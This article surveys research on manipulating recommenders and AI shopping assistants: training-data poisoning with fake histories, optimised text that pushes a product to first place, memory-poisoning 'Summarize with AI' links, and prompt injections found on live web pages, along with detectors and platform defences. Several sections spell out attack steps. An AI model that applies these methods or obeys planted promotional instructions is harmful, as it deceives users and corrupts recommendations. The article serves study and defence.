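In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) attacked a recommender that gives each item a code of three numbers. For shop products, an embedding model first turns the title and description into a vector. A second network compresses this vector and finds the closest entry in a codebook, which is a numbered list of reference vectors. It subtracts that entry, finds the closest match to the remainder in a second codebook, and repeats this with a third. The three entry numbers form the code. Similar products can share the first number. In the data, the codes of a digital caliper and a digital angle gauge both begin with 104.

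The recommender turns a user's history into a series of codes, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters generates the next code number by number. An item's probability is the product of the probabilities of the three numbers in its code. If the model gives the first number a probability of 0.5, the second 0.4 and the third 0.5, the item has a probability of 0.1.

The system can't try every code, so it uses beam search, which keeps only the most likely partial codes at each step. This can exclude a likely item. Suppose three first numbers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search keeps two. If only one item's code starts with the third number, that item has a probability of 0.2. The search drops it even if the best item under the first number has a probability of only 0.05. Real systems keep more candidates, but a target is reachable only if the search keeps its partial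 code at every step.

### A target tied to another product

In AlignPoison, the attacker wants the target recommended to people who have just chosen a certain popular item, the trigger. A seller of hose clamps, for example, might want to reach everyone who has just bought the caliper. Unlike the trigger in IndirectAD, this one has to be in the user's own history. The attacker tries to increase

Pr(target is in the top K | the user's history ends with the trigger).

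This is a data poisoning attack. Each fake history consists of one or two opening items, then the trigger, then the target. After retraining, the model should treat the target as a likely next choice after the trigger.

The attacker can see the catalogue, submit any history to the recommender and read the list it returns. The model's parameters, the item codes, other people's histories and the popularity figures all stay hidden. The attacker uses queries to choose the opening items:

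1. Submit each catalogue item as a history and count how often every other item appears in the returned lists. These counts stand in for popularity.
2. Build short openings from the items in those lists.
3. Submit each opening and note the trigger's rank. Discard the opening if the trigger doesn't appear.
4. Score the remaining openings. The score rises with the popularity of the opening's items and with the trigger's rank.
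5. Divide the fake histories among the openings in proportion to exp(score/α), where α controls how evenly to spread them.

If two openings score 0.8 and 0.3, the first gets about 73 percent of the fake histories when α is 0.5 and more than 99 percent when α is 0.1. An α of 0.5 worked best in the experiments, which suggests that attacks are less effective when they rely on very few openings.

Zhang and colleagues argue that fake histories must suit the way the model decodes. If the model already expects the trigger after an opening, real users probably reach the trigger that way too, so the attacker is training the model on situations that will occur. Popular openings should occur more often. On the office products data, with fake histories making up 0.5 percent of the training data, choosing openings by both the trigger's rank and the opening's popularity raised the target's hit ratio at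 3 by 16.6 percentage points. Rank alone raised it by 11.2 points. Popularity alone raised it by 4.8 points, less than the 10.0 points from random openings.

These results support using both signals, but they don't show that item codes cause the weakness. The attacker never sees a code and could measure the trigger's rank the same way on an ordinary sequential recommender. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the attack on one for comparison.

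### Results at two poisoning rates

The researchers drew triggers from the 20 most popular items and targets from the least popular 20 percent of the catalogue. They gave each target its own trigger but don't explain how they chose the pairs. A seller would start with her own product and look for a trigger that works well with it, perhaps by testing several on a surrogate model, so the average over these pairs may understate what she could achieve.

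The table shows how many percentage points each attack added to the target's HR@10. Every test history ends with the trigger.

| Dataset | Share of fake histories | Random items, no trigger | Random items, then trigger | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial supplies | 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
| Industrial supplies | 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
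| Office products | 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens (short videos) | 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| MicroLens (short videos) | 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

Most of the effect comes from putting the trigger directly before the target. Carefully chosen openings helped considerably at 0.5 percent, but at 1 percent on office products, random openings did almost as well in the top ten and slightly better in the top three and top five. On MicroLens, doubling the fake histories did not improve the attack. Another method, which fills the openings with very popular items, dropped from 11.5 to 5.0 points on office products when the attacker doubled the fake histories. The paper gives no error margins, so some of these differences may come from chance variation in training.

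The absolute numbers help explain why so little poisoning is enough. On the industrial data, 1 percent is about 370 fake histories if each counts as one of the 36,619 training interactions. Dividing them among 20 trigger-target pairs would give each target about 18 fake buyers who had just bought its trigger. Real buyers of a popular caliper then buy many different things, so 18 fake purchases of the same clamp could make it one of the most common next choices.

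In one example, a user had bought cutting oil, an angle gauge and the caliper. The clamp was not in the clean model's top 50 but ranked first after the attack.

If 2 percent of users have just chosen the trigger, a rise of 52.4 points among them means the target reaches only about an additional 1 percent of all users. That could still be valuable to a seller who wants to reach those buyers.

Zhang and colleagues prepared test data for users without the trigger but don't report how often the model recommended the target to them, so it is unclear whether the model recommends the target only after the trigger. They did measure accuracy for users whose histories end with some other item. On MicroLens, HR@10 for the items users actually chose fell from 0.06 to 0.04 at the lower poisoning rate. On the two shop datasets it rose by 0.02. Poisoning is unlikely to improve a recommender, so changes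 of this size may be mostly noise.

The attack needs few queries to choose its openings. Limited to 100 queries on MicroLens, it kept 22.5 of its 23.2 points, and with 20 it kept 18.4. The researchers tested ways to detect the attack but none to remove it. FAP, the detector that worked well against UBA, caught at most 1.2 percent of the fake users when set to flag 1 percent of real ones, which is about as well as guessing. A second detector, which looks for unusual internal representations, had an AUC between 0.64 and 0.71, but it examined only the opening and the trigger. Checking the last step might work better, because a dozen or more people buying the same obscure clamp straight after the same caliper would be conspicuous.

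### A sentence as the target

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) attacked a shopping assistant that reads product descriptions and writes a list of recommendations. They invented a catalogue of coffee machines and added an optimised string of text to one machine's description. This was a white-box evasion attack on Llama 2, an open model whose gradients anyone can compute.

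The attacker has to turn the wish for first place into particular words. Kumar and Lakkaraju used the opening of a numbered list, with the product's name in first place. The loss is

−[log p(first target token) + log p(second target token) + …],

where each probability assumes that the model has already written the target tokens before it. If a target has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the model will write all three with a probability of 0.09, and the loss is about 2.4. The attacker uses gradients to find promising replacements for tokens in the added text, tries a number of them on the model and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

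The target's wording affects how difficult the attack is. A long target sentence adds more terms to the loss, including terms for words that don't matter to the seller, such as a polite introduction. A short target leaves the model free to write the rest, but it can be too short. If the target were only the product's name at the start of the answer, the model might go on to explain why it is too expensive.

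One of the two coffee machines rarely appeared in the recommendations, while the other usually came second. The added text made both much more likely to come first. The result for the rarely recommended machine is stronger evidence of the attack's power, because that machine had to get onto the list and rank above every other product. Moving the other machine to first place would usually have improved its rank by only one. The order of the products in the assistant's input can also affect its answer, so the researchers tested optimising the text over shuffled orders as well as a fixed one.

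Llama 2 dates from 2023, and an invented catalogue with two target products is a small test. Later in 2024, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues reported in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* that text designed to promote low-ranked products also worked on Perplexity, a commercial search engine that writes its answers. Some companies have already tried to get AI assistants to recommend them.

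Tests on a newer model found much smaller effects, though under different conditions. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a recommender based on Llama 3.2 and fine-tuned on people's histories. Before training, they changed words, letters or punctuation in the titles of five unpopular books. The books had not appeared in anyone's top 50 before the changes, and afterwards they reached 0.02 to 0.07 percent of users. These edits didn't aim at a target answer, so the results don't show whether the 2024 method would still work.

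### When the answer uses other words

A seller's attack can fail to produce the target sentence and still give her what she wants. Suppose she sells a lamp and her target answer is a list that begins with the lamp's name. The table shows invented probabilities for two versions of her product description.

| Description | Exact target wording | Other wording with the lamp first | Lamp first in total |
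|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Version A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Version B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The loss is about 1.6 for version A and 3.0 for version B, so the attacker's algorithm would choose A, even though the seller would much prefer B. The loss counts only one wording of the recommendation, so the algorithm discards text that makes the model recommend the lamp in different words.

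The same problem affects evaluation. With exact string match, an attack counts as successful only if the model's output contains the target sentence. For version B, the measured success rate would be 5 percent, although the lamp comes first in 65 percent of answers. The test can also count a failure as a success, for example when an assistant lists the lamp first but then warns that it overheats and advises the customer to buy the second one.

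A better test records which product each answer recommends and at what rank. Kumar and Lakkaraju used a fixed wording to compute the loss but judged the results by the product's rank. A program can find the product names in a plain list. Free text needs more care, because the assistant may shorten a name, mention a product only to reject it, or recommend several products without ranking them. Human readers or a second language model can classify such answers, ideally without knowing which product the attacker wanted to promote.

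The evaluator also needs answers from before the attack. If the lamp already comes first in 60 percent of answers, a rate of 65 percent afterwards is a small gain. Models often vary their wording between runs, so one answer per question is not enough to measure the gain.

Exact match is appropriate for item codes because no other code would recommend the same item. It also suits an attacker who cares about the words themselves, such as a company that wants an assistant to repeat its slogan.

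### One, three and five targets

A seller may want to promote several products at once. Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack in *VENOMREC* on VIP5, a recommender that uses product text and images. Their attacker controls 0.1 percent of users (39 accounts in the clothing data) and can change those users' histories, reviews and images. The attacker knows which public text and image models the recommender is built on, but not its fine-tuned parameters.

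The method first finds best sellers in the target's category and averages their combined text and image vectors. It then edits the target's text and image in turn to move the target's combined vector towards that average. After each round, it checks which words and parts of the image most affect each other in the public models and edits those next. Guan and colleagues argue that changing only the text or only the image is less effective because the unchanged part keeps the combined vector in place. On the clothing data, editing the two separately put the target in the top 20 for 56 percent of users, while coordinated edits put it there for 72 percent. The method alters the image's features rather than its pixels, so a real attacker would still need a picture that produces those features.

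The researchers sampled targets at random from the least popular 20 percent of items. The table shows the average hit ratio per target. The last column is this ratio times the number of targets, which gives the average number of targets in each user's top 20.

| Number of targets | HR@10 per target | HR@20 per target | Targets in an average top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.717 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.290 | 0.87 |
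| 5 | 0.010 | 0.130 | 0.65 |

Guan and colleagues attribute the decline to a "competition effect", in which the targets take places from one another, and to a fixed budget shared among several targets. Competition can't be the whole explanation. If each of the five targets could reach 72 percent of users by itself and lost its place only to other targets, at least 72 percent of lists would still contain one of the five. But the lists average 0.65 targets each, so no more than 65 percent can contain any. The gap is much larger in the top ten, where at most 5 percent of lists can contain any of the five, compared with 26 percent for the single target.

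Most of the loss therefore probably comes from weaker promotion of each item, or from the sample including harder targets. A researcher could separate these causes by promoting each of the five items alone, then promoting all five together with five times as many accounts. Whether a seller benefits from targeting three products instead of one depends on how far down the list her customers look. With three targets, slightly more of her products appear in the average top 20, but fewer than half as many appear in the top ten.

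Guan and colleagues don't report how many items the recommender ranked for each user. Without an attack, it placed the user's real choice in the top 20 for 34 percent of users, which is high for a catalogue of 23,033 products. The model may have ranked only a short list of candidates, which would inflate both this figure and the target's hit ratio.

VENOMREC's advantage over simpler methods also varies. On the toys data with a larger version of the recommender, adding the target at random places in the controlled users' histories put it in the top 20 for 95 percent of users, compared with 96 percent for VENOMREC. The three defences tested on the clothing data, none of which examines images, did little to stop the attack. The best of them, which removes rare words from the altered text, lowered the top-20 hit ratio from 0.717 to 0.682, and from 0.732 to 0.636 in a second test setting.

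### When the attacker does not know the prompt

The operator of a language-model recommender usually gives the model a system prompt, a hidden set of instructions that it receives along with the user's history. An attacker who trains a surrogate without this prompt may get a poor copy of the recommender. Zhao and colleagues designed the PUDA attack to reconstruct the instructions.

The attacker sees 20 percent of the platform's interactions. The attacker gives the language model GPT-4o examples of histories and the items people chose next, and GPT-4o generates several instructions that could connect them. The attacker tests each instruction on the surrogate model, has GPT-4o combine the best two and vary other good ones, and repeats this until the best score stops improving. The attacker also submits slightly altered histories to the real recommender to get more training data for the surrogate.

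The attacker then uses GPT-4o to rewrite the target's title in the style of items that the surrogate often recommends, while keeping its meaning close to the original. The attacker also creates fake accounts, equal in number to 2 percent of real users, whose histories start with a popular item and are meant to resemble normal behaviour.

The targets were five of the least popular items in each catalogue. The table shows their hit ratios in percent, so 0.04 means four users in 10,000.

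| Dataset | HR@10 before | HR@10 after | HR@50 before | HR@50 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.0105% | 0.0405% | 0.0317% | 0.0927% |
| Goodreads | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.0657% |
| Steam | 0% | 0.0105% | 0.0843% | 0.1635% |

Zhao and colleagues report a gain of about 3.9 times in NDCG@50 on the beauty data. The number of users with a target item in their top ten rose from about 4 to 16 out of 40,226, and the attacker needed roughly 800 fake accounts to do this. The NDCG@10 of 0.0408 percent is slightly higher than the hit ratio, which is impossible for a single target, so the researchers may have combined the five targets in a way they don't explain.

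PUDA's attacker lacks the prompt but has other advantages over the attacker in AlignPoison, as the next table shows.

| Attack | What the attacker can see | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Lakkaraju | The model, its gradients and the full prompt | One product description |
| Zhang and colleagues (AlignPoison) | The catalogue and lists for any submitted history | Up to 1% of training histories |
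| Guan and colleagues (VENOMREC) | The underlying public models and best-seller lists | Histories, reviews and images of 0.1% of users |
| Zhao and colleagues (PUDA) | 20% of interactions and a limited number of lists | The target's title and fake accounts equal to 2% of users |

AlignPoison can be used even when the recommender's prompt is hidden, because the attacker sends each query to the real recommender, which applies its own prompt. The attacker needs to reconstruct the prompt only when building a surrogate. Zhao and colleagues found that their reconstructed prompts produced better surrogates than prompts from two other methods did. They didn't test a surrogate with the real prompt or with a simple guess, so it is unclear how much hiding the prompt protects the recommender.

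The hit ratios of PUDA and AlignPoison are not comparable because PUDA counts all users, while AlignPoison counts only those who have just chosen the trigger.

### Detecting edited product text

A platform can check product text before the recommender processes it. *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2027) does this with a language model that improves its own rules. During training, GPT-3.5 receives an honest text and a manipulated one and has to tell which is which. After three mistakes, a stronger model, GPT-5, compares the texts, identifies the signs GPT-3.5 missed or misread, and revises the written rules. To check a new text, GPT-5 uses the current rules and the three most similar training examples, then gives a verdict with reasons.

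Yang and colleagues targeted a random tenth of the 10,620 musical instruments and accessories in an Amazon dataset, and all 1,318 businesses in a Yelp dataset. They used six known attacks to alter the targets' titles with typos, punctuation, replacement words, added praise or a complete rewrite. They kept only the alterations that had raised the target's exposure, and reserved 30 percent of the data for testing. The test therefore covers manipulations that work, but only for targets that a title change can promote.

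| Detector | Amazon: attacks caught | Amazon: honest texts flagged | Yelp: attacks caught | Yelp: honest texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Language model with similar examples | 79% | 5% | 65% | 4% |
| Language model with instructions only | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| Unusual-text detector (perplexity) | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

GuardAgent was weakest against replacement words, especially on Yelp, where business names vary so much that an odd word hardly stands out. The perplexity detector, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, missed nearly all attacks at the low false-alarm rate the researchers set.

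GuardAgent also detected every example of DrunkAgent, an attack on product descriptions that was not in its training data. This is encouraging, but the published example contains explicit commands to the model and long strings of exclamation marks, which make it far easier to recognise than a fluent advertisement.

As with the photo detector, false alarms would outnumber the attacks caught if manipulation were rare. With 100 manipulated titles among the 10,620 Amazon products, GuardAgent would catch about 88 and wrongly flag about 316 others. Yang and colleagues recommend human review for important decisions. They don't measure how much the targets' exposure falls once the platform removes the flagged text.

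PUDA's rewritten titles are the most natural next test for GuardAgent, since they stay close to the original meaning and add plausible product details. VENOMREC's edited reviews might also leave signs in the text, though GuardAgent does not analyze images. AlignPoison changes no text, so a platform would have to look for it in the purchase histories.

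## What real companies tried to make AI assistants recommend

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far and usually sampled the targets themselves. But security researchers at Microsoft (2026) found 31 companies that had tried to plant instructions favourable to themselves in the memory of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning".

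### Links that ask to be remembered

Many assistants store facts about a user, such as current projects or standing instructions, and use them in later conversations. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens an assistant with a request already filled in. In that request, the companies also told the assistant to remember them.

The companies try to change what the assistant has stored about one user and don't alter any training data, so this is an evasion attack, although Microsoft calls it "poisoning". It is much like adding clicks to somebody's history in a sequential recommender, except that that attacker needed access to the victim's account, and here the user triggers the change by clicking the button. The company only needs to know what kind of link each assistant accepts. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes Microsoft's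 screenshots, in which one real site had buttons for six assistants side by side.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind ("over 50" in the post's summary). The 31 companies came from 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, software and recipes. Microsoft does not name them but describes them as real businesses rather than hackers or scammers.

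### Promotion for a whole topic

The post prints seven of the prompts with the names removed. The table describes what each company wanted.

| Company | What the assistant should remember it as | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Education service | A trusted source | Citations |
| Event-planning service | The leading platform | Event planning |
| Financial blog | The preferred source | Cryptocurrency and finance |
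| Security vendor | An authoritative source | Research on its security topics |
| Health service | A source of citations and expertise | No topic given |
| Unspecified website | An authoritative source | Citations |
| Maker of sales software | A product with a list of selling points | Sales teams |

These are all custom-built targets, and most differ from those in the experiments. Five of the seven companies wanted the assistant to rely on their website as a source, which is not the same as recommending a product. Only the sales software company supplied something close to an advertisement. Microsoft also mentions instructions to recommend a company first, the nearest equivalent to first place in a ranked list, but none of the seven examples contains one.

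The companies also tried to influence future conversations. In the experiments with written target answers, the attacker tries to get one product to the top of a list, whereas the company behind the financial blog wanted to influence every later answer about finance.

A general assistant has no fixed catalogue or set list length, so HR@10 has no direct equivalent. To measure success, a researcher could write a set of finance questions, ask each one several times with and without the stored instruction, and count how often the assistant cites the blog. The result would depend on the questions, and a citation may not bring in any customers.

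The companies had little control over who received the instruction. It reached people who clicked a button on the company's own page or in an email, and many of them already knew the company. A seller looking for new customers would gain less from them than from strangers. Because the examples are anonymous, we also can't tell whether the companies were market leaders or little-known newcomers, so we can't use them to test Su and colleagues' assumption that real attackers mostly promote unpopular items.

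Some companies may not have chosen the wording themselves. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools that provide ready-made buttons, including a code package called CiteMET. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to increase a site's chances of being cited in AI answers. If several companies installed the same tool and kept its default text, the 31 companies made fewer than 31 independent choices of target. That could also explain why so many of the examples contain requests for citations.

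### What the counts leave out

The figure of 50 refers to different prompts, not to emails, clicks or affected users, so it doesn't show how many inboxes each prompt reached. Microsoft also doesn't report how many links its researchers checked, so a rate can't be calculated from these figures.

Most of these buttons sit on web pages, so a search of emails would also miss a company whose link nobody emailed. Microsoft notes that all the prompts asked for a lasting effect, but its researchers counted only attempts to influence memory. They would have excluded a link that asked for praise only in the current answer.

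Microsoft gives no success rate either, reporting only that the effect varied between assistants and changed over time. In a demonstration for the post, an assistant stored a fictitious website as the user's preferred source for productivity advice. The demonstration does not show that the assistant's later advice changed.

Several steps must succeed before a company benefits. In an invented example, 10,000 people see a button, 200 click it, the assistant stores the instruction for 100 of them, 20 of those later ask a relevant question, and the instruction changes the answer for 5. Microsoft did not measure any of these steps in its study. Even a count of stored instructions would overstate the effect if many of those users never asked about the topic again.

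### Instructions hidden in web pages

Other companies put instructions in the text or code of their own web pages, where an assistant may read them while answering a question. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which a model reads someone else's instructions along with the material it is supposed to use.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. After adding pages from two other search services and checking the matches partly by hand, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites). About a tenth of these injections, on 139 hosts, were meant to improve somebody's reputation. Many others were meant to disrupt AI systems or stop them from reusing the site's content.

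The next table shows what the reputation injections asked for. One injection can count in several rows.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Promote content or a product | 1,040 | 35 |
| Cite the page as a source | 542 | 2 |
| Give a positive review | 502 | 85 |
| Add links to a website | 346 | 10 |
| Favour a job candidate | 48 | 23 |

Forced citation accounts for many injections but appears on few hosts. One text that demands citations appears 541 times on a single host, so that site probably accounts for nearly all the injections in this row. Positive reviews were the most widespread aim, whereas in Microsoft's seven examples the most common aim was to become a trusted source.

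The two studies probably found different practices. The prompts Microsoft published politely ask the assistant to summarise a page and remember its publisher. They don't tell it to ignore anything, so a search for typical injection phrases would miss most of them. But both studies suggest that attackers copy one another or use the same tools. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the injections in their data.

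Google separately searched archived web pages up to February 2026 and also found sites that tried to make assistants promote their business over others. One example, reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, promoted a real-estate company in Delaware and Maryland. Another looked as if an automated marketing tool had written it. Google gives no count of these promotional injections. It reports that malicious injections, such as attempts to steal data or delete files, rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but that figure doesn't include promotional ones.

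Some promoters are scammers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found injections that promoted a phishing site posing as a well-known betting platform. The owner of such a site wants to deceive people who follow the recommendation, so even a brief success could be profitable.

### How models respond to planted instructions

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6 percent. The rate was 3.9 percent when the model received only the page's plain text, which does not show whether an instruction was in a comment or an invisible element. It was 0.2 percent when the model received the web server's complete response, partly because some models could not process such long inputs. The sample included injections with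 all kinds of aims, so these figures are not success rates for promotion. The test did not involve memory.

A promotional instruction can even hurt the company it is meant to help. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds from nine brands and asked for recommendations. The target was a pair made by Edifier, chosen because it had competitive specifications but little name recognition, so its success would depend on the documents. In one test, Paeng added an explicit instruction to one of the four documents about Edifier. In another, he added only persuasive material, such as an emotional story and a false claim to be number one.

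The table shows how often the earbuds were among the first two recommendations.

| Model | Original documents | Explicit instruction | Persuasive material |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 40% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 66% |

The instruction helped Edifier on GPT-4o-mini, and results on three newer GPT models went in the same direction. On Sonnet and Opus, it lowered the earbuds' ranking without any warning to the user. Paeng attributes this to the Claude models' safety training, but the experiment can't isolate the cause because model families differ in many other ways.

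He also replaced the altered document with a review of another brand. Opus then recommended the Edifier earbuds in 28 percent of trials, compared with 8 percent when the instruction was present. The instruction therefore seems to have made Opus less likely to recommend the brand even based on the three unaltered documents. Sonnet recommended the earbuds in 8 percent of trials in both cases, as if it had ignored the altered document. Each of these percentages comes from only 50 trials.

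Paeng points out that a competitor could exploit this by planting an obvious instruction that favours its rival, turning a promotion attack into a demotion attack. A platform that saw only the text would then blame the wrong company.

Persuasive material worked better than the explicit instruction on all three Claude models. On Opus, the gain over the original documents was small enough to be due to chance. A company that exaggerates in ordinary prose might therefore do better than the companies Microsoft found, and a search for suspicious commands would not detect it.

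In Paeng's experiment, the model reads the instruction along with the user's question. *Bad Memory* (2026), which tested rules planted in the memory files of AI agents, is closer to Microsoft's cases. One rule told the agent to recommend an American Express card in every answer about finance. In a published example, Claude Opus 4.7 identified the rule as a likely injection and refused to follow it. It cited the rule's placement in a file for general behaviour, its unusual emphasis and its conflict with the user's own instruction to stay neutral between brands. It left the user to decide whether to delete the rule, so the rule remained in memory for later sessions. A less emphatic rule would give a model fewer clues, especially if the user had never asked for neutrality.

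### Protections and platform rules

Microsoft lists four protections in its own assistants: filtering known injection patterns, separating the user's instructions from outside content, letting users see and control stored memories, and monitoring for new attacks. Microsoft also says that some behaviours reported earlier no longer work in Copilot, but gives no figures.

Separating instructions from outside content may help less against these links than against text hidden in a web page. The link puts the company's words in the box where the user normally types, so they look like the user's own request. People also have good reasons to ask an assistant to remember a source they trust. A more direct protection, which Microsoft's list does not include, would be for the assistant to ask the user for confirmation before storing anything from a request that a link filled in.

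The post advises users to check where a button leads before clicking it and to delete memories they don't recognise. It also gives security teams queries to find links to assistants where the link contains words such as "remember" or "trusted". These searches are easy to run, but a company could avoid them by choosing other words, and they would also flag links that people wrote for their own use.

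Google's spam policies for web search now cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in Google Search, and offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google published this clarification on May 15, 2026, and applied existing rules rather than adding new ones. Such a penalty could badly hurt a company that depends on visitors from Google, but the policy doesn't mention the memory of other companies' assistants, so a button that targets ChatGPT may fall outside it.

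### Products in conventional ranking manipulation

Search Engine Journal's *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* compares attempts to influence assistants with older tricks, such as fake marketplace reviews and networks of websites that link to one another. Google's policy bans several ways of paying for a better position in search results, including buying links and sending people free products in exchange for posts with links.

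The policy's examples give some idea of what such sellers promote. They include an educational site that hosts sponsored reviews of payday loans, a medical site with a page about the best casinos, a business publication that links to a shop for CBD oils, and a site that shows search engines a travel page but shows visitors discount drugs. Google wrote these examples to explain its rules, so they aren't a count of enforcement cases.

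In the first three examples, the seller relies on the reputation of an established site. The companies in Microsoft's study instead tried to make the assistant treat their own sites as reputable. Microsoft warns that the assistant's trust may extend to comments and forum posts on the same site, which would let outsiders promote their own products there.
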